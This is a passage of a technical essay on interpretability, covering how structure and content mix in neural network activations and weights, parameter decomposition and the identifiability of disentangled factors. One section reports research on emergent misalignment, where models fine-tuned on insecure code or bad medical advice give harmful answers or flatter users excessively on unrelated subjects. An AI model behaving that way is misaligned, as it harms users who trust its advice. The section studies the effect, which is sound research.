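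A balanced dataset prevents the correlation but not every trace. Suppose the activation has three coordinates, (*m*, *n*, *mn*), and every kind of sentence is equally common. LEACE deletes *n*. It leaves *mn*, whose average is zero for both topics. A later layer can then recover the topic with two rectified units:

*n* = max(0, *m* + *mn*) + max(0, −*m* − *mn*) − 1

For biology, *m* + *mn* is 2 or −2, so the formula gives 1. For business, the sum is always 0, so the formula gives −1. The coordinate *mn* is an interaction term.

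*LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Even a perfect geometric division would leave the two parts correlated if structure and content are correlated in the texts. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) notes that the part of an activation inside a concept's subspace and the part outside it are both caused by the preceding text. It therefore measures what each part contributes by pairing them as if they were independent, including in combinations that would never occur in a real activation.

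### Splitting the attention scores

Attention scores are a natural place to look for an asymmetric relation, because they compare two vectors. Multiplying the query and key weights gives a matrix *M*, and the score with which *x* attends to *y* is *x*ᵀ*My*. Like any square matrix, *M* is the sum of a symmetric part, (*M* + *M*ᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (*M* − *M*ᵀ)/2. Swapping *x* and *y* leaves the symmetric part's contribution to the score unchanged and reverses the sign of the antisymmetric part's contribution.

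Let *M* have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let the parasite be (1, 0) and the host (0, 1). The symmetric part has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and the antisymmetric part has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Then:

- parasite attending to host scores 2 = 1 + 1
- host attending to parasite scores 0 = 1 − 1

The symmetric part contributes 1 in either order, so the difference between the two scores comes entirely from the antisymmetric part.

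This split avoids one problem with projections, since exchanging *x* and *y* means the same thing in any coordinates and requires no inner product. Yao and colleagues describe another problem. Transforming a head's queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose doesn't change the scores, so the angles between queries have no fixed meaning. The split avoids this ambiguity because the transformation doesn't change *M* either.

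But the antisymmetric part also depends on content. For any *x* and *y*, its contribution in this example is *x*₁*y*₂ − *x*₂*y*₁, which depends on how much each thing resembles a parasite and how much it resembles a host. In general, an antisymmetric matrix is a sum of terms *k*(*uv*ᵀ − *vu*ᵀ), where *u* and *v* are two kinds of content that the head treats unequally. If the vectors for the subsidiary and the parent company are perpendicular to those for the parasite and the host, the term for the parasite and the host gives the companies zero in both orders, so the head would need another term for companies. One term would be enough if the network represented the subsidiary like the parasite and the parent like the host, but then earlier layers would already have done the abstraction.

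The antisymmetric part is also insufficient on its own. Like the differences PrediNet computes, it can't represent mutual dependence, because its contributions in the two orders always add up to zero.

A head's attention patterns don't determine the split either. The head converts each row of scores into shares, so adding the same number to a whole row has no effect. In the example, subtracting 2 from the first row of scores gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1). This matrix is symmetric, but it produces the same attention for the parasite and the host as *M* does.

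In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) measured the split in trained models. They showed that when a model learns to predict the token at position *i* from the one at position *j*, training adds a multiple of the table *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼᵀ to *M*. A model that fills in missing words, such as BERT, uses each position to predict the other, so the updates are roughly symmetric. A model that predicts the next word, such as GPT, uses only earlier positions to predict later ones. They proved that this one-way prediction tends to produce a few columns with large entries.

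Their symmetry score compares the squared sizes of the two parts. In the example, these are 4 and 2, so *M* counts as more symmetric than antisymmetric, although the antisymmetric part determines which order scores higher. Their directionality score measures whether large entries are concentrated in a few rows or in a few columns. Both *M* and its antisymmetric part score zero on this measure.

Across language, vision and audio, models that see the whole input had more symmetric matrices than models that predict the next token, whose matrices were more directional. When Saponati and colleagues trained 12-layer models, the middle layers of the next-token models became strongly antisymmetric. Starting with symmetric matrices usually helped the models that see the whole input. On Wikipedia text, a 4-layer model reached its usual final error with 73% less training, and a 12-layer model with 20%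 less. The 12-layer model did not benefit on one of the three datasets.

These findings concern the direction in which a model processes text, which has little to do with whether one thing depends on another. If "parasite" comes before "host" in the text, a next-word model allows "host" to attend to "parasite" but not "parasite" to "host", whichever of them depends on the other. Saponati and colleagues also did not test whether the antisymmetric parts encode any relation between the things a text describes.

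### Sums and products

All three methods fail where structure and content multiply. This is easiest to see in the relation maps. The exchanges between capitals and largest cities suggested that two relations could use the same *W* and differ only in *b*. Suppose company X sells mainly to Acme and buys mainly from Bolt, while company Y sells mainly to Bolt and buys mainly from Acme. With a shared *W*, the model's preference for "Acme" over "Bolt" is a number for the company plus a number for the relation. The right answers require

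- X + sells to > 0 and Y + buys from > 0
- X + buys from < 0 and Y + sells to < 0

The two sums in the first line add up to the same total as the two in the second, so that total would have to be both positive and negative. A separate *W* for each relation solves the problem, but the relation then multiplies the company's vector instead of adding to it.

Projections have the same problem. They can remove *n*, the term that content adds to the activation, but they leave the product *mn*. Removing *mn* too can damage the structure. In a tensor product code, the direction that reverses the parasite and its host is perpendicular to the one that reverses the two companies. Erasing everything that differs between the topics would leave only the sum of those two directions, and that sum works only for typical dependents and providers.

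Attention scores are products, so they can represent a relation between two particular things. Splitting *M* gives two smaller products, each of which still multiplies the content of *x* by the content of *y*. To separate a role from its filler in such a product, a researcher has to fit both jointly. Zhang and McCoy's encoder does this, but it needs a list of the roles in advance.

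## Why are the two mixed in the weights, and can the weights be taken apart?

A fixed split of a weight matrix, such as the one into symmetric and antisymmetric parts, does not depend on how the network uses the matrix. A split based on that use might separate structure from content better. We first need to know how structure and content come to share weights, because that is what the split would have to undo.

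### How the mixing arises

A network usually has more features to represent than it has dimensions. It can still represent them all if it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. (The superposition catastrophe in binding is a different problem.) For example, three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- dependence: (1, 0)
- biology: (−0.5, 0.866)
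- business: (−0.5, −0.866)

The inner product of any two of the three feature vectors is −0.5. A unit that reads the dependence feature therefore receives 1 when only dependence is active, but 0.5 when the sentence is also about biology. In a text about a company that sells worm treatments, all three features may be active, and their vectors then sum to zero.

Features that rarely occur together can overlap with little harm. For example, a network could give biology and business the opposite directions (0, 1) and (0, −1) and keep (1, 0) for dependence alone. But a relation always occurs with some subject matter, so if it has to overlap with topics, the weights that read the relation also pick up the topic.

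Mixing can occur even without superposition, because every input passes through the same weights. The first section described a toy layer that doubled the structural value *s* and left the topic *b* alone. Its weights, with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), are the sum of two matrices:

- a structure component with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1)
- a content component with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5)

The first weight, 1.5, is 1 from structure plus 0.5 from content. The network stores only the total, so you can't tell from the weight alone how much came from each.

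Training does not keep the contributions apart either, because the loss measures only how closely the outputs match the right answers, not how the network computes them. The toy network that learned dependence once for each subject made no errors, so it did not need to merge the two units to fit the data. Weight decay favors small weights, but small weights do not necessarily keep the contributions separate.

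Finally, structure is often correlated with topic in the data. Suppose that every forward sentence in training is about biology and every reverse sentence is about business, so *s* and *b* are always equal. A unit that computes *ps* + *qb* and must output *s* is right whenever *p* + *q* = 1. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical gradients and end at 0.5. The unit then outputs 0.5 for a forward sentence about business and for a reverse sentence about biology. A few exceptions in the training data would eventually push *p* to 1 and *q* to 0, but the rarer they are, the longer this takes.

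### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that compute the same output in different ways. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. A hidden unit's activations across all the pixels can also be displayed as a picture, so the researchers could see how each network builds up its output.

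One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, each drawn by a neural network. Visitors picked one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next batch by varying the weights and connections of the parents' networks. One lineage led to a skull. To make the other network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into regular layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

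In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and later units build on it, with different units for features such as the eyes and the mouth. Symmetry appears in the trained network only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. When the researchers varied single weights in the evolved network, one opened the mouth and another made an eye wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. Varying a weight in the trained network distorted the picture in ways with no apparent meaning.

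Kumar and colleagues say the evolved network has a unified factored representation, meaning that it stores each regularity once and keeps independent things separate. They call the opposite a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores the same regularity in several places, and entangled because the pieces interfere with things they should not affect. The toy network that learned dependence twice is fractured but not entangled.

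Neither a standard change of coordinates nor varying the weights in random directions showed the trained network to be as orderly as the Picbreeder one. A more serious concern is that Picbreeder's visitors chose among small variations on the parent pictures, which favoured lineages where small changes gave appealing pictures. Varying single weights therefore tests something close to what the visitors had selected for. The skull is good evidence that networks with identical outputs can be organised very differently, but weak evidence about how often gradient descent produces disorder.

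In a follow-up, Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for a practical consequence. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on something new. Their simplest task used the function |*x*|, which a network can build from two rectified units:

output = *k* × [max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)]

Changing *k* changes the slope for positive and negative *x* at once. Lehman and Stanley trained networks on positive *x* only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small steps, 20 times. They then measured the error for negative *x*. Networks built by hand around the symmetry forgot much less than networks trained from scratch. But when the new target was a sawtooth, which is unrelated to the slope, the hand-built networks did worse.

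The results for pictures were similar. The researchers repeatedly trained the networks on part of the skull, to open its mouth and close it again. The rest of the face survived in the evolved network and deteriorated in the trained one. When they trained the networks to draw an X on one side of the skull instead, both forgot heavily. Adding spare units to the evolved networks also increased forgetting.

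The most convincing result comes from ordinary networks trained to draw a butterfly. Adding a term to the initial training that rewarded internal left-right symmetry reduced later forgetting by 47%. Rewarding top-bottom symmetry, which the butterfly lacks, increased forgetting. Neither network came from Picbreeder, so the way people bred the pictures can't explain the difference.

The test mainly detects entanglement, though. A network could store the two slopes separately, as *a* × max(0, *x*) + *b* × max(0, −*x*). Training on positive *x* changes only *a*, so this fully fractured network forgets nothing. In the unified network, the slope for negative *x* changes halfway through each cycle, although nobody trained it there. Whether that change is useful generalisation or damage depends on what the trainer wanted.

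### Do tiny image networks tell us about language models?

Each of these networks learned one picture or one simple function, while a language model learns from a vast range of text. That variety might force it to store each regularity only once. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they worked in a toy domain and present the extension to large models as a hypothesis. Lehman and Stanley say they have no method ready for training frontier models.

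In reply, Kumar and colleagues point to uneven behaviour in language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong in all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed to replace every other word in a sentence. They also cite research on the inner workings of models, including findings that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by a rough estimate and that a model of the board game Othello relied on many narrow rules about particular squares.

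The behavioural examples involve very few trials and have other explanations. Replacing words in a sentence conflicts with keeping it grammatical, which isn't a problem for a list of numbers. A single shared procedure could also fail more often on some inputs than on others. GPT-4 no longer made the counting error, but Kumar and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it had unified its arithmetic or only seen more examples. The findings about internal rules are stronger evidence, but an estimate that works alongside other calculations is not necessarily a redundant copy of them.

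Some evidence points the other way. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on artificial sequences whose hidden causes came in separate parts. In one experiment, a joint representation of all the combinations would need 242 dimensions, while a factored one, with separate dimensions for each part, would need only 10. (Five parts with three states each give these numbers, since 3⁵ − 1 = 242 and 5 × 2 = 10.) The transformers tended towards the factored form. However, this result concerns activations, and the weights may still be mixed even when the activations are factored.

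### How parameter decomposition works

To find out whether a language model's weights are organised or fractured, researchers have to take them apart. Parameter decomposition tries to write the weights as a sum of components, each of which performs one small part of the network's computation. In Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method works roughly like this:

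1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of many subcomponents of the form *uv*ᵀ. Each one measures how much of the direction *v* its input contains and writes that amount along *u*. This is the simplest kind of matrix. There may be more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
2. Put whatever the sum misses into a remainder, so that everything together equals the original weights.
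3. Train a second network to estimate, for each input, how important each subcomponent is, from 0 to 1.
4. Weaken the unimportant subcomponents, in any combination, and penalise any change in the output.
5. Penalise the number of subcomponents judged important, then adjust everything and repeat.

The fourth step guards against components that cancel out. If one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5. A method that tests only the removal of both might wrongly classify them as unimportant. Earlier versions chose combinations to remove at random, while Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combinations whose removal damages the output most.

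The matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) shows how this can separate structure from content, and how it can fail. One candidate split is into the structure and content components given above. Another is into the two columns, which read *x* = *s* + *b* and *y* = *s* − *b*. Both splits add up to the right matrix, and all the components are of the simplest kind, so the choice depends on how many components each sentence needs. With reverse and business coded as 0, as before, the counts are:

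| Sentence | *s*, *b* | Structure and content split | Column split |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward, biology | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| reverse, biology | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| forward, business | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| reverse, business | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, the first split needs 1 component on average and the second needs 1.25, so the method would separate structure from content. If instead 90% of biology sentences are forward and 90% of business sentences are reverse, the first split still needs 1 but the second needs only 0.65, so the method would choose the mixed components. The same correlation that can cause a network to learn the wrong thing during training can therefore also cause the method to split the network incorrectly.

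### From toy models to language models

Braun and colleagues published the first of these methods in early 2025. Each of its components was as large as the whole network, so it required a great deal of compute. A successor later that year introduced the simpler subcomponents. Both methods were demonstrated on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted the successor to transformers and applied it to GPT-2 small, but only to explain the model's behavior on two sentences about athletes.

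In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed an entire small language model. Many subcomponents in its attention layers were spread over several heads, so studying one head at a time would have shown only pieces of them. The team also used the subcomponents to manually edit the part of the model that predicts emotion words.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the computation needed by explaining only how the model processes chosen inputs and leaving the rest of each matrix in a catch-all component. They extracted the subcomponents that the same model uses to process CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, with about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition had needed. A model made only of these subcomponents behaved much like the original on CSS, but its predictions were very poor on English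 and on other programming languages.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) worked on models of up to eight billion parameters, but decomposed only one weight matrix in each for their main comparison. They paired each weight component with a feature of the activations and trained the components to reproduce that matrix's output rather than the output of the whole model.

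| Source | Network | Inputs explained | Subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and Smith | GPT-2 small | two sentences | 96 active |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 4 layers, 67 million parameters | general text | 9,972 |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey | the same | CSS | 1,638 |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey | 12 layers, 85 million parameters without embeddings | two prompts | 248 |
| Cao and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, one matrix each | general text | 36,864 per matrix |

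To measure interpretability, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one text from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their components and 20%, no better than guessing, with those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. But they achieved this by dropping two of the original requirements, that the components add up to the weights and that any combination of unneeded ones can be removed. Their components may be easier to understand but less certain to be the parts the network uses.

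### Roles and tokens in a recovered circuit

Christensen and Smith also decomposed a toy transformer whose circuit shows more clearly which parts respond to a role and which to a token. Each input was a series of random tokens with a special marker somewhere along it and again at the end. The model had to output the token that followed the first marker. In the first layer, the position after the first marker attends to the previous position and stores the information that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the position with that information and copies its token.

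The model has two layers with one attention head each, so there are six matrices for queries, keys and values. Five of them needed one subcomponent each. The second layer's value matrix, which carries the copied token to the end, needed eleven and used about five at a time.

The first query matrix and the second key matrix each have a single subcomponent, and both were active at the position after the first marker, whichever of 128 tokens was there, so they respond to a role. The eleven value subcomponents carry the identity of the token that fills it. There are too few for one per token, but choosing five out of eleven gives 462 combinations, enough to distinguish all 128. The other three subcomponents are active at a marker. Because a marker always has the same role, the experiment can't show whether they respond to the role or to the token.

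This is close to a division of the weights into structure and content. But Christensen and Smith drew the tokens at random, so role and token were not correlated, and the role was only "comes right after the marker", which is much easier to compute than "depends on".

The circuits from models trained on real text are less tidy. Vigouroux and Sharkey studied two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the models complete with "np" and "pd". In the four-layer model, 77 subcomponents processed the two lines. They compared these subcomponents with separate decompositions of each line. Of the 77, 32 matched both, 18 matched only numpy, 19 matched only pandas, and eight had no strong match.

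The 32 shared subcomponents might represent the relation "is abbreviated as", and the others its fillers. The others do behave like fillers. In the 12-layer model, swapping the output directions of two pairs made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", with little effect on other text. But the shared subcomponents could also respond to words that occur in both prompts, such as "import", and some of them were active at the start of every line in that model. A better test would use a third library, because a subcomponent for the relation should also work on a name and abbreviation that were not part of the decomposition.

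Some subcomponents seem to combine a pattern with its subject matter. Vigouroux and Sharkey found one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. This looks like the fracture that Kumar and colleagues describe, in which a model has a separate mechanism for the same pattern in each domain. However, different things follow an indent in the two languages, so treating them differently may help the model predict the next token.

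The two sentences about athletes also gave components that mix relation and content. Christensen and Smith found a subcomponent that was active only on "Woods". Suppressing its directions made GPT-2 less likely to say that Tiger Woods plays golf but left the fact about Kobe Bryant and basketball largely unaffected, so the subcomponent stores a particular fact rather than the relation "plays". After the change, the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so it apparently stores the link from Woods to golf separately from the link from golf to Woods.

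### Changing one subject without changing the others

If subjects share weights, a change made for one subject can affect the others. Developers encounter this in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. Later researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Soligo and colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

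A small calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a question produces two activations. The first is 1 for any request for advice. The second is 0.5 if the subject is medicine and −0.5 otherwise. The harmfulness of the answer is the inner product of these activations with two weights. Both weights start at 0, and fine-tuning uses only medical questions.

Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the medical activations, (1, 0.5), to the weights. When harmfulness on medical questions reaches 1, the weights are (0.8, 0.4), and harmfulness on other subjects is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The weights (0.5, 1) would also give 1 for medicine, but 0 elsewhere. Gradient descent on medical questions never reaches them, because they are not a multiple of (1, 0.5). A preference for small weights also favours (0.8, 0.4), whose squared length is 0.8 rather than 1.25. To get the narrow solution, the developer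 has to penalise changes in the answers on other subjects.

In this example, harmfulness elsewhere is 60% of harmfulness in medicine, however long the training lasts. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a similar regularity in five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user excessively, and measured how often the trait appeared in the training subject and in others. They converted each rate to a position on the normal curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% became −1, 0 and 1. For each pair of subjects, the converted rates fell close to one straight line across models and training settings.

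Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along the line. A developer could reduce the spread this way, but mainly by making the model learn less in the intended subject too. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slope of the line for unsafe advice differed by at most 0.13, both across weight-decay settings and between full training and low-rank updates. The line was less reliable for predicting a model that had not been used to fit it. For unsafe advice, it typically explained about two thirds of the variation in the new model's rates.

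The choice of layers made more difference. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. Suppose the rate of unsafe answers to medical questions rises from 16% to 84%. If the rate on do-it-yourself questions also starts at 16%, it would rise to about 60% with the first slope and about 40% with the second. Later layers may distinguish subjects more sharply, as a larger second activation does in the example above, but the study does not establish this. For excessive flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the trait spread to other subjects nearly in full.

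A general part of this kind may be less general than it seems. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to test questions whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the fine-tuning data, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 at the best layer. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning advice into code, roughly halved misaligned answers on average. In an Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on medical advice increased its misalignment.

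These results are evidence against a single harmfulness direction that works across all datasets. They don't rule out a small shared part, which can exist even when cosine similarity is low, as with function vectors. Surface features can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but that much of this effect came from a difference in response length.

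This complicates the idea of dividing a weight update into a general part and a subject part. In the example, the narrow update (0.5, 1) raises harmfulness only in medicine, but this depends on both weights. The first raises harmfulness by 0.5 on every subject, and the second adds another 0.5 in medicine and cancels the first elsewhere. If a developer removed the second weight as the "medical part", the model would be moderately harmful on every subject.

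In a real model, nobody knows these two activations in advance. Cao and colleagues suggest applying parameter decomposition to the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning, to find which mechanisms changed, but they leave this to future work. In the medical example, the decomposition would also need questions about other subjects, because (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 1) have exactly the same effect on medical questions.

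## Is there one correct split to find?

Testing the model in the medical example only on medical questions would not show which of the two weight updates it had received. A split into structure and content can have the same problem. A split is identifiable if the available evidence determines it, apart from differences that don't matter, such as the order of the parts. Whether a split is identifiable depends on what the investigator can do, and experimenting on a network reveals more than collecting data.

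### Independent factors from observations alone

A disentangled representation keeps different factors of the data, such as an object's shape and position, in separate parts. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee finding such factors from unlabelled examples without assumptions about both the model and the data. Many researchers had hoped that enough unlabelled examples would be sufficient.

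Two standard normal variables are enough to show the idea. Let *z*₁ measure the direction of dependence in a sentence, from strongly reverse (negative) to strongly forward (positive), and let *z*₂ measure the topic, from business to biology. If the two are independent, their joint density is

(1/2π) exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the two variables by 45 degrees:

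*w*₁ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 and *w*₂ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2

Rotation preserves distance, so *w*₁² + *w*₂² equals *z*₁² + *z*₂², and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are also independent standard normal variables. But each mixes direction and topic equally, so changing only the topic of a sentence changes both *w*₁ and *w*₂.

Suppose some function *f* turns *z*₁ and *z*₂ into a sentence. The sentence could equally have come from *w*₁ and *w*₂, through a function that undoes the rotation and then applies *f*. Both accounts predict the same sentences with the same frequencies, so no amount of text can show which is true. A method that uses only text gives the same answer whichever account is true, so its answer is wrong in at least one case.

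The theorem applies to two or more independent factors with any joint density, normal or not. Infinitely many invertible transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one almost everywhere. For factors that are not normal, one can build such a transformation by converting each factor to a normal variable, rotating, and converting back. The proof requires independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

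Something similar happens with yes-or-no factors. As before, let *s* be 1 for forward sentences and *b* be 1 for biology. Let *t* be 1 when exactly one of *s* and *b* is 1, which happens for forward sentences about business and reverse sentences about biology. If *s* and *b* behave like two fair coin flips, *t* is also a fair coin flip, independent of *s*. The pair (*s*, *t*) describes the four kinds of sentence as fully as (*s*, *b*) does. We therefore can't use the frequencies of the sentences to justify choosing *b* over *t*, even though a person would find *t* an odd factor.

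Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods that try to find factors without labels. Each method trains a network to compress a picture into ten numbers and redraw it, with a penalty meant to separate the factors. They ran each method with every combination of six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven sets of images with known factors, then scored how well each of the 12,600 networks had separated the factors.

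On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Choosing a good network without labels was also difficult. Using the best settings from one set of images on another produced a network that matched or beat a randomly chosen one 59.3% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. Networks with higher scores did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples.

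The theorem is true whatever these experiments show, but a method could still succeed on real data if its built-in assumptions happened to fit. The assumptions in these six methods did not fit reliably, even on simple images. It is also unclear what the scores measure. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer version with over 14,000 networks, reports that different scores did not always agree on which networks were disentangled.

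### Pairs that share a structure

One way around the theorem is to use pairs of examples that have something in common. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) studies pairs such as two versions of a photograph with different colours. It calls the part that stays the same "content" and the part that may change "style". In a pair like "The parasite depends on its host" and "The subsidiary depends on its parent company", the shared part is the relation, so relational structure is "content" in the paper's terms and domain content is "style".

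Their proof makes three main assumptions:

- a smooth, invertible function turns continuous hidden variables into each observation
- both members of a pair have exactly the same values for the shared variables
- the remaining variables change at random, either all together or a few at a time

The shared and varying parts don't have to be independent, and the shared part may influence the varying part. This is a major advantage for text, where structure and topic are often correlated.

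A suitable encoder is guaranteed to recover the shared variables as a block, up to an invertible transformation. The encoder must give both members of a pair the same output, so it can't use anything that varies between them. Its outputs must also be as spread out as possible, so it can't discard anything the members share. Without this second requirement, it could give every sentence the same output. Contrastive learning approximates both requirements by pulling the representations of paired examples together and pushing those of unrelated examples apart.

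The guarantee doesn't determine the individual variables within the block. If the shared variables are the direction of dependence *m* and the certainty of the statement *k*, the encoder may output (*m* + *k*, *m* − *k*) or a more complicated mixture. The guarantee also doesn't cover the rest of the representation. If one part holds *m*, a second part could hold either the topic *n* or the mixture *n* + *m*, since either one, together with *m*, determines both variables. Removing content with a projection leaves a similar choice about what to keep.

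Anything that every pair has in common will also end up in the block. If the dependent is always the smaller of the two things, the block will include relative size. To prevent this, someone has to choose pairs that differ in everything except the relation, which requires already knowing what the relation is. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that designing the changes between paired images is arguably a weak form of supervision.

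### Environments, labels and restrictions

Data from more than one source can also rule out the rotated factors. Suppose that in one collection of texts *z*₁ and *z*₂ both have variance 1, while in another *z*₁ has variance 4 and *z*₂ still has variance 1. In the second collection, the covariance of the rotated factors is

(4 − 1)/2 = 1.5

so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are no longer independent. If we know that the true factors are independent in both collections, and that some linear map recovers them, only *z*₁ and *z*₂ remain, up to their order, signs and scales. But the collections must affect the factors differently. If both variances rose to 4, the covariance would stay at zero and the second collection would not help.

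When the factors combine nonlinearly, the distributions have to vary more. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite methods that use an extra variable, such as a time stamp or an environment label, and require the factors to be independent once its value is known. These methods typically aim to recover the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each, so strengths of 1, 2 and 3 might come back as 1, 8 and 27. Text may not meet the independence requirement, because within a collection of biology articles, for instance, forward sentences may be about parasites more often than reverse sentences are.

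Labels determine a factor more directly, but only the factor they describe. If every sentence is labelled with its direction of dependence, a method can learn *s*, unless something else in the training sentences predicts the label equally well. These labels do not determine whether the other factor is *b* or *t*, because both are independent of *s*. Labelling the topic as well determines the other factor, as in the crossed design of two structures and two domains.

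Another option is to restrict how the factors combine. If the data are a linear, invertible mixture of independent factors, at most one of which is normal, linear independent component analysis can recover the factors up to their order, signs and scales. For example, if *z*₁ and *z*₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, their possible values fill a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives *w*₁ and *w*₂, whose possible values fill a diamond, so *w*₁ can reach its largest value only if *w*₂ is zero. The rotated factors are therefore dependent, and we can tell from the data which version is right. The convert-rotate-convert trick is ruled out here because it isn't linear.

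This guarantee would suit activations that are sums of independent concepts along fixed directions, but not a tensor product code, which multiplies roles by fillers. The linear method would still produce a list of directions for such a code, but the theorem would give no reason to believe they were the roles.

### Defining separation by symmetry

The guarantees so far assume that the data have true factors and ask whether a method can find them. Higgins and colleagues proposed a definition of separation based on changes to the world in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018). The changes must form a group, which means that one can combine any two of them and undo any of them. The group must also be a product of smaller groups, one for each kind of change. A representation is then disentangled with respect to that product if it meets two conditions:

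- changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it first and making a corresponding change to the code
- the code splits into parts, and each smaller group changes only its own part

*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) notes that this definition does not restrict how a change acts on its own part. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) uses a stricter version, which requires each change to multiply its part by a matrix. A part can have several dimensions, and it must have several to represent the rotations of a three-dimensional object, the example in *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020).

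In the running example, let *R* reverse the dependence, let *T* switch the topic between biology and business, and let *m* and *n* each be 1 or −1. The code (*m*, *n*) meets the definition because *R* changes only *m* and *T* changes only *n*. The code (*m*, *mn*) fails because *R* changes both numbers. So the definition can rule out a code that statistical independence could not.

But the definition can do so only after someone has explicitly chosen the smaller groups. The same group of changes is also the product of *T* and the combined change *RT*, which reverses the dependence and switches the topic at once. In the code (*m*, *mn*), *RT* changes only *m*, since *mn* stays the same when both *m* and *n* change sign, and *T* changes only *mn*. For this product, the disentangled code is therefore (*m*, *mn*), not (*m*, *n*).

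There is also a topological objection. If the encoder is continuous, meaning that small changes to the input make only small changes to the code, some factors can't have separate parts of the code. For example, all orientations of a circle look the same, so as an ellipse gradually becomes a circle, the codes for its different orientations must come together. But if orientation has its own part of the code, which changes in shape do not affect, those codes must stay as far apart as they were. A continuous encoder therefore can't give the ellipse's shape and orientation separate parts.

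Allowing more dimensions for orientation does not solve this. For an ellipse with elongation *e* and angle θ, the code (*e* cos 2θ, *e* sin 2θ) works, shrinking smoothly to (0, 0) as the ellipse becomes a circle. But both numbers depend on elongation as well as angle, so the code does not separate the two.

Dependence can raise the same problem. Suppose a network stored the direction of a dependence in one part and its strength in another. As the strength approaches zero, forward and reverse dependence become the same, but the direction part would still have to represent them differently. A single signed number combines direction and strength, so it can pass from forward to reverse through zero without a jump. A network may therefore mix two factors because of how they relate to each other.

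### Why a trained network is a different case

Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies to a learner that cannot control the data it receives. But someone studying a trained network can write two sentences that differ only in topic and compare the activations. In the example of the two normal variables, *z*₁ would stay the same while *w*₁ and *w*₂ both changed, showing that the rotated factors mix topic with direction.

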